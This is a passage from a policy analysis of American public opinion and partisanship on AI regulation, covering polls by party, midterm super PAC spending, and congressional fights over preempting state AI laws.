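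Republicans don't oppose all cooperation. Only 19% of them told Gallup that the country should develop AI alone, so most of those who rejected a broad coalition either preferred working with a few close allies or had no opinion. Fox News didn't offer respondents the option of working with only a few allies. In the Engagious dial tests, most of the conservative men who worried about China also supported a binding agreement. A treaty that restrains China may appeal to people who wouldn't want to coordinate American rules with Europe, but a pollster would have to ask about both to find out.

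In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) used a conjoint experiment to separate the effect of international cooperation on support for a policy from the effects of its other features. In December 2025, they showed 14,239 people in seven countries, including 2,012 Americans, pairs of invented regulatory proposals. Each proposal put either safety or innovation first, gave authority to either governments or companies, and applied either nationally or internationally. Because these features varied at random, the researchers could estimate how much each one added to a proposal's appeal.

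Americans preferred safety to innovation and government authority to company authority, but showed no clear preference between national and international rules. The study doesn't report American results by party, so an even split could mean that Democrats and Republicans took opposite sides, as they did in the Fox News poll. Across all seven countries, left-right ideology made little difference to preferences on any of the three features.

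Democrats and Republicans have similar goals for competition with China but favor different ways of reaching them. The AI Policy Institute asked whether AI policy should give priority to keeping powerful AI from America's enemies and maintaining the country's advantage, or to giving developers the freedom to innovate. The first option was chosen by 77% of Democrats and 74% of Republicans. But Republicans were more supportive of export controls, while Democrats were more open to international cooperation. Cybersecurity requirements, which would help stop foreign governments from stealing AI technology, may be easier to agree on, with at least 65% support in each party.

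One poll that asked voters to weigh safety rules against Chinese leadership was less encouraging for advocates. In March 2026, Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters whether the bigger risk was limited regulation of AI companies or strict regulation that might allow countries like China to become the world leader. Of those voters, 43% said limited regulation, 33% said strict regulation, and 23% weren't sure. Among Republicans, 48% called limited regulation the bigger risk, compared with 42% of Democrats, so the floor (the lower of the two parties' shares) was only 42%. People could choose either answer and still support a modest testing law, but the result suggests that the China argument can at least make many voters hesitate.

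There is less evidence that the environment divides the parties on AI. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to choose a ban on local data centers, which could partly reflect concern about water or energy use, distrust of technology companies, or distrust of an industry close to the president. A pollster could separate these explanations by asking people who choose a ban to give their main reason in their own words.

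### State laws

A federal law preempts state rules when it stops states from making or enforcing them. Only 16% of voters in the AI Policy Institute's survey wanted to bar states from regulating AI. In both parties, the most popular choice was to let states regulate until Congress passes a law.

| View | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| States should not be allowed to regulate AI | 16% | 20% |
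| States may regulate until Congress acts | 54% | 47% |
| States should set their own rules | 19% | 20% |
| Not sure | 11% | 13% |

As with the overall figures, both sides of the dispute can count the middle group as supporters. With that group included, at least 67% of each party supports letting states act now, and at least 67% supports federal rules that eventually replace state ones.

Some people in the middle group may want a federal law at least as strict as New York's before state rules end, while others may accept a much weaker one. The question didn't describe the federal law. A more useful version would ask whether a state should be able to keep a stricter rule after Congress passes a national minimum, because the people who wrote the FRONTIER Act disagreed on that point.

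### Which objections have pollsters tested?

The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan called AI "far too important to smother in bureaucracy", according to RCR Wireless' *University of Maryland survey found that support for AI regulation crosses party* (2025). Opponents of regulation also make more specific arguments, some of which have been tested much more fairly than others.

Skeptics argue that AI is speeding up drug discovery and giving more people access to legal and medical expertise, and that early rules would sacrifice some of those gains. The AI Policy Institute summarizes this argument in its report, but its respondents mostly read only that regulation might slow innovation. The Maryland survey was a better test because its respondents read that AI might help create life-saving drugs and detect tumors earlier, and later that too much caution could forfeit many possible benefits. Although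 65% of Republicans and 57% of Democrats found that later argument convincing, the floor for government tests was still 81%. In neither survey were people asked to accept a particular loss, such as a one-year delay to a new cancer treatment.

**Burdens on small firms.** The polls above mention compliance costs for AI companies and higher prices for consumers, but none of the questions about a safety rule mentions possible harm to small businesses. A law that applies only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue would exempt small developers, but a small company that pays to use a frontier model could still face higher prices. A fair question would describe both the exemption and this indirect cost.

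**Ground ceded to China.** Pollsters have tested this argument most directly on international cooperation, where the AI Policy Institute found a floor of 49%, and on regulation in general, where Napolitan News Service found 42%. The Maryland arguments about domestic tests and audits didn't mention China, so their high floors don't show how well support for those proposals would hold up against an industry campaign about losing the race. When the AI Policy Institute asked people to choose between reviewing advanced models and helping companies stay ahead of foreign competitors, the floor for safety review was 62%. But the safety option listed cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks, while the other option offered only quick development.

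A company that sells the same AI system across the country could have to meet different testing and reporting requirements in each state. TechNet raised this problem repeatedly in its poll but gave respondents little reason to support state laws. The AI Policy Institute gave no arguments for either side in its question. Neither poll measured what people would choose after hearing both that different rules can be expensive and that states have acted while Congress has not.

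A campaign could test all four objections on one audit bill by randomly splitting each party's respondents into five groups. One group would get a neutral description, and each of the others would get one objection. If the floor were 75% with the neutral description, 70% after the argument about small firms and 52% after the argument about China, the campaign would know to prepare an answer to the China argument before its opponents started advertising.

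## Check whether AI is becoming a partisan issue

Republicans and Democrats agree on many AI proposals, but that could change if their leaders take opposite sides. President Trump has pushed back against slowing AI development, and many Democrats won in November after campaigning against technology companies. In polls, Democrats and Republicans already differ by about 20 percentage points on whether the government should regulate AI more, though majorities of both parties still say it should.

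### How an issue becomes partisan

Few voters have time to study how the government should oversee frontier models, so many follow politicians they trust. Political scientists call a politician's stated position a party cue. An issue typically becomes partisan when leaders of one party take a position and leaders of the other party oppose it. Voters who follow politics learn which position their party holds and move toward it. Donors and activists then support candidates who hold that position, so dissenters have more trouble winning primaries. As a result, the party's next leaders agree with each other more, and voters get a clearer cue.

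Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, studied why many early state AI laws avoided this. They surveyed 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 and examined the debates over laws that passed in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. They identify four possible triggers of partisan conflict:

- competing definitions of the problem
- the policy tools that legislators propose
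- the groups that take part in the debate
- the existing policy area to which politicians attach the issue

Idaho's legislature was considering transparency rules for software that assesses the risk of releasing defendants before trial. Criminal justice reform already divided the parties, so supporters presented the bill as a question of how to govern AI. A computer science professor's testimony helped their case. The cash bail industry also backed them because the software threatened its business. In Colorado, limits on facial recognition won support from both parties when legislators connected them to schools and law enforcement instead of only to criminal justice.

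Jacobson and colleagues call this strategy "subsystem shopping", or looking for the policy area where a proposal will meet the least partisan resistance. They also warn that early agreement can make the parties seem closer than they are. A Republican may accept a transparency rule because it demands little of companies, while a Democrat may accept it as a first step toward something stricter. Their disagreement appears only when someone proposes the stricter rule. Since the state frontier laws mostly require transparency and incident reporting, bipartisan votes for them are weak evidence of how the parties would vote on a shutdown bill.

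The study covered only laws that passed, which excluded bills that failed because of party conflict. Only about 2% of the 7,355 legislators the researchers contacted took part, and those who did may have been unusually interested in AI.

Other evidence suggests that local officials were already divided by party. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports that, in surveys from 2022 and 2023, Republican local officials were less supportive than Democratic ones of AI regulation in general and of rules to make AI systems safe, robust and fair. Both differences were statistically significant (p < 0.001).

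The public may divide along party lines over what to do about lost jobs. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a survey of about 6,000 adults in the United States and Canada. People who saw AI as a threat preferred policies that delay or stop job losses, while optimists preferred retraining and other help for workers. These beliefs lined up with existing political preferences. But the latent class study by Rafe and colleagues found that party barely predicted how worried people were. Both results could be right if the parties have similar numbers of worried members but favor different solutions.

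### How far a leader can move voters

*Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues* reports a large survey experiment on 24 policy issues. The researchers tested whether 48 messages containing arguments and evidence still persuaded people when their own party leader, Donald Trump or Joe Biden, took the opposite position. The leader's position often moved opinion more than the message did, but the researchers found no evidence that it made people less receptive to the message.

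Suppose an argument for audits raises Republican support by 4 points and Trump's opposition lowers it by 6. If the two effects add up, as the experiment suggests, support falls by 2 points with the argument and 6 without it. Advocates would then have reason to keep making their case even when a party leader opposes them.

*Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking* found in an experiment that people who considered an issue important were less willing to follow Trump toward a position unusual for their party, but more willing to follow him toward a traditional one. If Republicans see AI regulation as a liberal policy, Trump's opposition could therefore have the most influence on those who care most about AI. But many Republicans may not see safety rules that way, and the experiment wasn't about AI.

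One experiment on AI varied a candidate's party instead of a leader's name. Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, a research group that opposes federal preemption of state AI laws. They used a national sample and larger samples from six states, five of which lean Republican. Each respondent learned whether a local candidate for Congress was a Democrat or a Republican, along with one position the candidate held:

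- AI companies should be liable for harms to children.
- The law should limit state AI regulation.
- The government should speed up permits for power plants that serve data centers.

Respondents said whether a candidate's position on AI policy made them more or less likely to vote for that candidate. Trump voters strongly favored Republicans who supported liability, and Harris voters strongly favored Democrats who did. Republicans nationally were roughly neutral about limits on state regulation. In Michigan and Louisiana, Republican-aligned voters were much less willing to support candidates who favored such limits, even though Trump had signed an order seeking a national framework.

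That result doesn't prove that Republican voters will defy Trump. The question didn't mention his position, and many respondents may not have known it. People are also poor judges of whether one issue would change their vote, as Toscano and Stone acknowledge.

Two advocacy polls had no comparison group, so they can't separate people's views on AI policy from their reactions to Trump. Demand Progress (2025) told Democrats that Trump and some Republicans were the main sponsors of a bill to block state AI rules, and 70% of those Democrats wanted their party's leaders to oppose it. We can't tell how many would have said the same without hearing Trump's name. *Republicans Overwhelmingly Back White House's AI Oversight Proposals* (Rocco) reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation found strong Republican support for testing and audits. At the time, Trump had been speaking about the need for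 AI safeguards and the White House was considering an order on oversight, so some Republicans may have supported the rules because he seemed to.

A campaign could measure the effect directly by describing an audit bill to three random groups of Republicans. One group would read only the description. Another would also read something Trump has said in favor of AI safeguards, and the third would read his objection to slowing AI development. His mixed record allows researchers to test both cues without deceiving anyone. To detect a drop in support from 70% to 65%, each group would need

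n = 7.85 × (0.21 + 0.2275) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,400

people, or about 4,200 Republicans altogether. The campaign should repeat the test with Democrats, because a quote that lowers Republican support could raise Democratic support and widen the gap from both sides.

### The partisan gap since 2025

In April 2025, Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues at UMass Amherst found that 66% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans supported strict government regulation of AI. They concluded that the parties are "of one mind", partly because party made no significant difference after adjusting for ideology, age, income and other traits. But ideology and party overlap heavily in the United States. If conservatives are less supportive of regulation and most Republicans are conservative, adjusting for ideology removes much of the difference between the parties, while legislators still face the unadjusted 12-point gap.

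Lundgren and Tallberg provide better evidence that ideology itself matters little. Across the seven countries they studied, people who saw AI as a high risk and people who knew more about it were more supportive of regulation, but political ideology had no clear effect. Because this result is an average across countries, it could still hide a divide among Americans.

The other polls in the table asked different questions. Anderson and Bishop (2025) measured worry about AI in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, and the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* asked whether the government had done too little to regulate AI.

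| Poll | What respondents said | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eichen and colleagues, April 2025 | They support strict regulation | 66% | 54% | 12 points |
| Anderson and Bishop, June 2025 | They are more concerned than excited about AI | 51% | 50% | 1 point |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March 2026 | The government has done too little to regulate AI | 77% | 53% | 24 points |
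| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | The government has done too little to regulate AI | 80% | 58% | 22 points |
| AP-NORC, shortly before the midterms | AI is developing too fast | About three-quarters | About half | About 25 points |
| Reuters/Ipsos, October 2026 | They support stricter regulation | 80% | 61% | 19 points |

The gap in support for regulation was 12 points in the 2025 poll and 19 in the 2026 poll, but that difference could come entirely from how the pollsters asked the question and whom they asked. A person can want rules stricter than today's without wanting strict ones, and Reuters/Ipsos reported the views of registered voters instead of all adults.

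The Annenberg survey is more useful because it repeated a question, mostly to the same people. The gap between the parties went from 24 points to 22. Treating the two waves as separate samples gives a change of −2 ± 10 points, so the survey found no sign of growing division but could have missed a moderate shift. Support for more regulation rose in both parties, though the 5-point rise among Republicans has a margin of error of about 8 points.

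Anderson and Bishop show why a small gap between the parties can be misleading. Democratic worry about AI rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023 and 51% in 2025. Republican worry fell 9 points, from about 59% in 2023 to 50% in 2025. Republicans were the more worried party by about 13 points in 2023, so the near-tie in 2025 could mean that the parties were coming to agree, or that they were moving toward opposite views and happened to be close that year. The Pew Research Center found that 52% of all adults were more concerned than excited in June 2026, but a national figure can't show which explanation is right, because it could stay the same if Democrats became more worried and Republicans less.

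In an AP-NORC poll reported by the Los Angeles Times, 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. The gap between the parties on that question was about 25 points. Roughly 8 in 10 adults considered it important to protect workers, and about as many said the same of keeping AI under human control. Most people in both parties considered both goals important. The parties differed more on other priorities, with Republicans more likely to emphasize economic growth and competition with China, and Democrats more likely to emphasize environmental harm. A Republican who thinks the pace is about right may therefore still support a rule that keeps AI under human control.

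### The subjects that divide the parties

The summer Annenberg survey also asked respondents how AI would affect several parts of life over the next ten years. The table shows the share who expected a negative effect.

| Subject | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The environment | 58% | 37% | 21 points |
| Jobs | 66% | 50% | 16 points |
| Education and skills | 46% | 33% | 13 points |
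| Accuracy of news and information online | 57% | 45% | 12 points |
| Privacy and data security | 74% | 65% | 9 points |
| Children's safety online | 66% | 57% | 9 points |

Each gap between the parties has a margin of error of about 7 points, so the exact ranking of the issues is uncertain. But the environment, which the parties fought over before AI, probably divides them more than privacy or children's safety does. This fits the argument that an issue becomes partisan when politicians tie it to an existing partisan dispute. An advocate who wants Republican support for an audit bill has reason to keep the bill separate from climate policy.

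An issue can also become more prominent without dividing the parties further. Between early 2026 and that summer, opposition to local data centers rose from 57% to 69% among Democrats and from 39% to 54% among Republicans. The gap went from 18 points to 15, a change well within the margin of error. So Republicans turned against data centers about as fast as Democrats did, while a Republican president was promoting their construction.

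### Whom voters trust on AI

Trust in the regulator has changed much more than support for regulation. The Pew Research Center asked people in 2024 and again in February 2026 how confident they were in the government and in companies. Pew's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* reports the shares with little or no confidence.

| Little or no confidence in | 2024: Democrats / Republicans | 2026: Democrats / Republicans |
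|---|---|---|
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 54% / 70% | 74% / 61% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 59% / 60% | 65% / 53% |

Democrats went from being 16 points less distrustful of government than Republicans to 13 points more distrustful. The most likely reason is that Trump replaced Biden as president. Anderson and Bishop's figures from March 2025 support this explanation. Only 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, while 54% trusted the European Union to do it, which suggests that they objected more to the US government as the regulator than to AI regulation itself.

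Democrats and Republicans had roughly the same view of AI companies in 2024, but by 2026 Democrats were much less favorable, according to The Washington Times (2026). In the same Harris survey, 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats said their opinion of AI had become more positive in the past year. Axios (2026) suggests that Trump's embrace of AI may be reassuring some Republicans, though it notes that Democrats are younger on average and young people worry about entry-level jobs.

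Neither party has yet convinced the public that it would handle AI better. AP-NORC found that about 4 in 10 adults trusted neither party on AI, and nearly 2 in 10 trusted both equally. Only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans preferred their own party. When Fox News asked voters in April to choose one party, 51% chose the Democrats and 46% the Republicans, and 84% of Republicans chose their own party. People who don't have a strong view of the parties' AI policies apparently choose out of party loyalty when they have to pick one.

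People answer along party lines even more when a question names politicians. In the early 2026 Annenberg survey, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said Kamala Harris would have done better than Trump on AI regulation. That 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight issues in the survey, and the gaps on immigration, inflation and the economy were 75 or 76 points. Still, the result suggests that opinion could divide quickly if voters began to see each AI bill as Trump's or the Democrats'.

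### AI money in the midterms

Donors and activists can harden a partisan division by choosing which candidates to help. In 2026, two networks of super PACs spent heavily on AI policy. A super PAC is a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates.

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Stricter oversight of AI | A single, lightly regulated national framework |
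| Prominent backers | Anthropic and its co-founder Dario Amodei | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman |
| Midterm spending | More than $63 million, by its own count | At least $54 million |
| Candidates for Congress it backed | 17 | 48 |
| Winners | 10 | At least 41 |

The table's spending and results come from NDTV Profit. Two of Leading the Future's races, including Senator Cindy Hyde-Smith's in Mississippi, were still uncalled in that count, so the group won 41 to 43 of its races, or 85% to 90%. Public First won 59% of its races.

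The Public First and Leading the Future networks each helped candidates from both parties. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, lead Public First. Leading the Future has separate Democratic and Republican arms.

In the most expensive of the contests, Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, ran in a Democratic primary for a House seat in upper Manhattan. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, and Public First spent $15 million for him. Bores lost in June despite the larger sum spent for him, but his defeat doesn't show that Manhattan Democrats rejected AI regulation. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) reports that Leading the Future planned to run ads about subjects such as immigration and economic opportunity, in some cases without mentioning AI. Crypto companies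 had used the same approach in 2024.

Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote major AI laws in California and Colorado, both won House seats with Public First's help. The network gave $3 million to a committee supporting Wiener, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Rutinel made his work on AI laws central to his campaign, which is some evidence that a candidate can run on the subject and win. The evidence would be stronger if he had won in a bad year for Democrats.

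In South Carolina, committees that supported the AI industry spent millions on Senator Darline Graham, a Republican whom Trump had chosen for the race. NDTV Profit reports more than $4.1 million, while UA.News reports a combined $4.8 million for two committees. Trump had won the state by 18 points, but Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat whose platform included stronger online protections for children.

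### Why win rates are a poor measure of public opinion

Leading the Future chose many candidates who were likely to win anyway. Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins* describes the group's spending on primaries in three reliably Republican House districts. In other primaries, the group supported front-runners, several of whom already had Trump's endorsement, according to Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC*. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* reports that most of the group's candidates in competitive races lost.

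An invented example shows how much the choice of candidates matters. Suppose every candidate in a safe seat has a 97% chance of winning, every candidate in a competitive seat has a 30% chance, and no voter cares about AI. A group that backs 40 safe candidates and 8 competitive ones should expect

0.97 × 40 + 0.30 × 8 ≈ 41 wins out of 48,

and a group that backs 7 safe candidates and 10 competitive ones should expect

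0.97 × 7 + 0.30 × 10 ≈ 10 wins out of 17.

These nearly match the two networks' results, even though the candidates' chances depend only on their seats. The real numbers of safe seats were probably different, but the win rates alone can't rule out this explanation.

The Democratic wave also affected both records. The Straits Times' *US midterms* explains that a president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections and that voters were angry about the cost of living and the war with Iran. Several Republicans whom Public First supported lost, while the Democrats it supported did better. If voters had been choosing mainly on AI, we would expect supporters of stricter AI rules in both parties to have done well.

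Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* that both networks largely stopped directly supporting candidates in most general elections. Many of their November "wins" therefore reflect money spent months earlier to choose a party's nominee. A primary victory may matter a great deal for policy if the nominee reaches Congress, but only a small part of the public votes in primaries.

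Even when a candidate wins, the group that paid for the ads may not get the policies it wants. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds, the Republican who won Florida's election for governor, but he later supported state AI regulations that the group's funders opposed. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the group's top beneficiaries, wants federal guardrails on AI.

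A better test would compare the shift in South Carolina's vote with the shift in similar states where neither candidate discussed AI. Graham received 46.5%, so she lost by at most 7 points, a shift of up to 25 points toward the Democrats from Trump's 18-point win. If Republicans lost as much ground in those states, AI probably had little to do with her defeat. A larger drop in South Carolina could still have other explanations, such as the candidates themselves.

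### Is the agreement likely to last?

Party leaders and donors show the clearest signs of division. Trump's resistance to a slowdown gives Republicans a reason to oppose stricter rules, and many Democrats now treat the AI industry as an opponent. Miller and colleagues report that Greg Casar, who leads the House progressives, said after the election that Democrats must protect Americans from "AI billionaires". The industry's biggest donors have also moved toward Republicans, who received most of the $116 million that Andreessen and Horowitz contributed. Ron Conway, the only named Democratic funder of Leading the Future, distanced himself from the group in October.

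Campaigning against technology companies could still appeal to Republicans, many of whom also distrust those companies. But it could also persuade them that AI rules are a way to punish Trump's donors. An advocate who wants votes from both parties should be careful about using this campaign language to promote an audit bill.

Not all Republican officials have followed Trump. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from his tax and spending bill, after 17 Republican governors opposed the ban. Republican leaders later tried to revive the ban and failed. Florida governor Ron DeSantis opposed Trump's effort to block state laws and proposed an AI "bill of rights", according to POLITICO's *Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump’s AI agenda* (2026). In Utah, the Trump administration opposed an AI safety bill from state Republicans. Voters in these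 states hear conflicting messages from leaders of the same party, which should slow any move toward a single Republican position.

Election losses may also push Republicans toward regulation. Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist, told Miller and colleagues that her party's message about beating China "did not resonate at all" where it was needed. She may be overestimating AI's role in the losses, since few voters named it as their main issue, but legislators who share her view could change their position anyway.

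The evidence suggests that the public is divided more over who should regulate AI than over whether anyone should. But that agreement is vulnerable. In the summer Annenberg survey, 58% of Republicans wanted more regulation, with a margin of error of about 5.5 points, so a modest shift could leave no clear Republican majority in favor.

### Indicators to watch

| Indicator | Latest reading | Sign of growing division |
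|---|---|---|
| Partisan gap on whether the government has done too little (Annenberg) | 22 points | More than about 32 points in a similar survey |
| Republicans who say it has done too little (Annenberg) | 58% | Below half in more than one survey |
| Adults who trust neither party on AI (AP-NORC) | About 4 in 10 | A large fall, with most partisans choosing their own party |
| Gap in distrust of AI companies (Pew) | 12 points | Further growth, especially if support for rules divides too |
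| Super PAC support | Both networks back both parties | Each network supports only one party |
| Republican officials who favor state AI rules | Include DeSantis and Utah legislators | They drop their bills or lose primaries over them |
| Effect of Trump's name on support for an AI bill | Needs a randomized test | Republicans and Democrats move in opposite directions |

The first threshold comes from the margin of error for a change in the gap, about 10 points. Pollsters need to keep the wording identical, report independents separately and define them the same way each time. In its press release on the early 2026 survey, Annenberg reported that 72% of independents thought the government had done too little, but its detailed results give 61% for a group that also includes people who didn't state a party.

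Leading the Future plans to keep spending in the 2028 campaign, so the candidates it backs will be known well before the election. If a Democrat then wins the presidency, Pew can repeat its questions about confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI. If Democrats regained confidence and Republicans lost it, that would suggest the trust gap depends on which party holds the presidency. If Democrats remained more distrustful, the gap would have a deeper cause.

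## Turn public agreement into legislation

According to Lau and colleagues, Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats from January 2027. Democratic leaders will be able to schedule a vote on an AI safety bill in either chamber, but they will normally need some Republican votes to make it law.

### How many Republicans a bill needs

Senators who oppose a bill can keep debate going, and ending debate normally takes 60 votes. A bill that passes both chambers goes to the president. If he vetoes it, Congress can still enact it with a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

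| Step | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 259 | 0 |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 259 | 31 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

These figures assume that every member votes and every Democrat votes yes. President Trump has promised to veto legislation that Democrats pass. If he vetoes an AI bill, its supporters will need a quarter of Senate Republicans and almost a fifth of House Republicans to override him. If someone persuades him to sign it, the bill will need only four Republican senators.

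Senators still vote across party lines on related subjects. On November 9 they voted 73 to 25 to advance an energy permitting bill that would also protect electricity customers from some costs of data centers, according to Crowell & Moring. Republicans held 53 seats, so at least 26 Republicans and at least 20 senators from outside the party voted to advance it.

Congress can avoid some of these obstacles. A budget reconciliation bill needs only a simple majority in the Senate, but its provisions must mainly concern spending or taxes, which rules out most safety requirements. Leaders can also attach a measure to a bill that Congress passes every year, such as the defense bill. Presidents are reluctant to veto that bill. Trump did so in December 2020, but Congress overrode the veto.

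### The ten-year ban on state AI laws

The parties' most visible agreement on AI so far was the Senate's 99-1 vote in 2025 to strip a provision restricting state AI regulation from Trump's tax and spending bill. In May of that year, Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who led the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed a pause on state AI regulation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told him it was "very difficult to imagine" complying with 50 different sets of rules. Republicans then put a ten-year ban on state AI rules in the bill. To fit the budget rules for reconciliation bills, senators turned the ban into a condition on federal money, so that states regulating AI would lose subsidies for broadband or AI infrastructure (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*). Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision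 From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) reports that the ban was the top priority for large technology companies including Microsoft and Meta.

Seventeen Republican governors (2025) asked congressional leaders on June 27 to remove the ban from the bill. They praised the rest of the bill and Trump's goal of American dominance in AI, but pointed out that Congress would suspend state AI rules for ten years without having written its own. Their examples included Arkansas's ban on sexually explicit AI images of real people and Utah's requirement that companies disclose when someone is dealing with an AI system. A day earlier, groups representing states, cities and counties had sent the leaders of both parties a letter, published by NASCIO (2025), the association of state chief information officers.

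Cruz tried to save the ban by negotiating with Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. Their compromise cut the ban to five years and exempted some state laws, including child-safety laws and Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which bars using AI to copy an artist's voice without consent. Critics pointed out that states could still lose those protections if a rule put an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Blackburn withdrew from the deal, saying it could let large technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives", as Deseret News (2025) reported. She and Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, proposed removing the whole provision. The Senate agreed on July 1 by 99 to 1, with only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican who opposed the larger bill, voting no.

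That result makes senators' opposition to the ban look firmer than it was. Cruz voted to remove it. Jim Steyer, who runs Common Sense Media, said that hours earlier it had looked as if the ban might survive, and Cruz claimed that the compromise could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had kept supporting it. Once the deal had collapsed, a senator gained little by defending a provision that was about to lose. A vote on the five-year version would have measured their opinion better, but Cruz withdrew that version.

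### Why the winning side has not written a law

The opponents had different reasons, and those reasons point toward different federal laws.

| Part of the coalition | Why it opposed the ban | What it might accept from Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Republican governors and state legislators | States should protect their own residents | A law limited to dangers that cross state lines |
| Parents and child-safety groups | Chatbot makers would have faced no rules | Strong national protections for children |
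| Musicians and other artists | States protect their voices and likenesses | A national right of the same kind |
| Critics of large technology companies | The companies would have escaped accountability | Duties that a regulator or court can enforce |

Blackburn was open to preemption in principle, but she wanted states to remain free to act until Congress passed "federally preemptive legislation like the Kids Online Safety Act" and an online privacy law, according to *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down*. She might therefore have voted for a federal bill with good protections for children even if it ended state rules on frontier models. Cantwell said after the vote that senators could now work on a national framework, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. By contrast, Dan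 Knodl, a Republican legislator in Wisconsin, told colleagues that Congress "shouldn't put handcuffs" on the states, Pluribus News reported.

Senators who oppose the same bill may not agree on an alternative. Suppose 40 senators want strict federal rules for AI, 35 want to leave AI to the states, and 25 want one light national standard. A ban on state AI laws would lose 75 to 25, but a strict federal law that overrides state laws would get only 40 votes, and a light one only 25. A strict federal law that lets states go further would have the best chance, because it would need only 20 of the 35 senators who want to leave AI to the states to reach the 60 votes needed to end a filibuster.

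### Later attempts at preemption

In November 2025, Republicans in Congress again looked for a way to stop states from enforcing AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). The White House wanted to put the ban on state enforcement in the defense bill. Governors Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, Spencer Cox of Utah and Ron DeSantis of Florida objected, according to Justin, a reporter for Bloomberg Government. Representative Doris Matsui (2025), a California Democrat, published a letter in which a group of lawmakers also objected. Congress did not pass the ban.

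Trump then signed an executive order on December 11, 2025. In it, he told the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the secretary of commerce to identify state laws that conflict with national AI policy. States with such laws could lose some of their federal broadband money, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

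An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration needs a court to rule that the law is unconstitutional or conflicts with federal law, or Congress to preempt it. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a statement that federal rules already override parts of laws like Colorado's AI Act. The privacy group EPIC replied that the commission had no authority to preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

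States may weaken their AI laws in response to lawsuits even without a ruling. Colorado replaced its AI Act in May 2026, while lawsuits against it by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI were still pending. EPIC said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits may not have been the cause, because Governor Jared Polis had wanted changes to the law since he signed it in 2024.

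In the House, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan tried to combine preemption with new federal duties. Their June 2026 draft would have preempted state laws for three years, and a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). On July 23, they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still protect minors, apply their general laws, and regulate businesses that use AI.

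Shortening the ban did not win over all of its original opponents. In 2025 Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican, called ten years "a lifetime in technology". At the panel Keith covered in December 2026, he said that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

Trahan's November outline instead proposes floor preemption, in which federal rules would replace weaker state laws but states could keep or pass stricter ones. This could attract states' rights Republicans, but it gives companies much less in return for accepting federal rules. It could also lead to lawsuits over which law is stricter. If one state requires faster incident reports and another requires more detailed ones, a judge may not be able to rank them.

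### The industry's case for one national standard

Companies that sell the same AI system everywhere can reasonably object to conflicting laws. Matt Schruers of the trade group CCIA gave the panel an example from online safety, where some laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they would need to collect or keep to do it. He also worries that states will define AI products differently. Schruers says the goal is a consistent national approach, not preemption "for its own sake."

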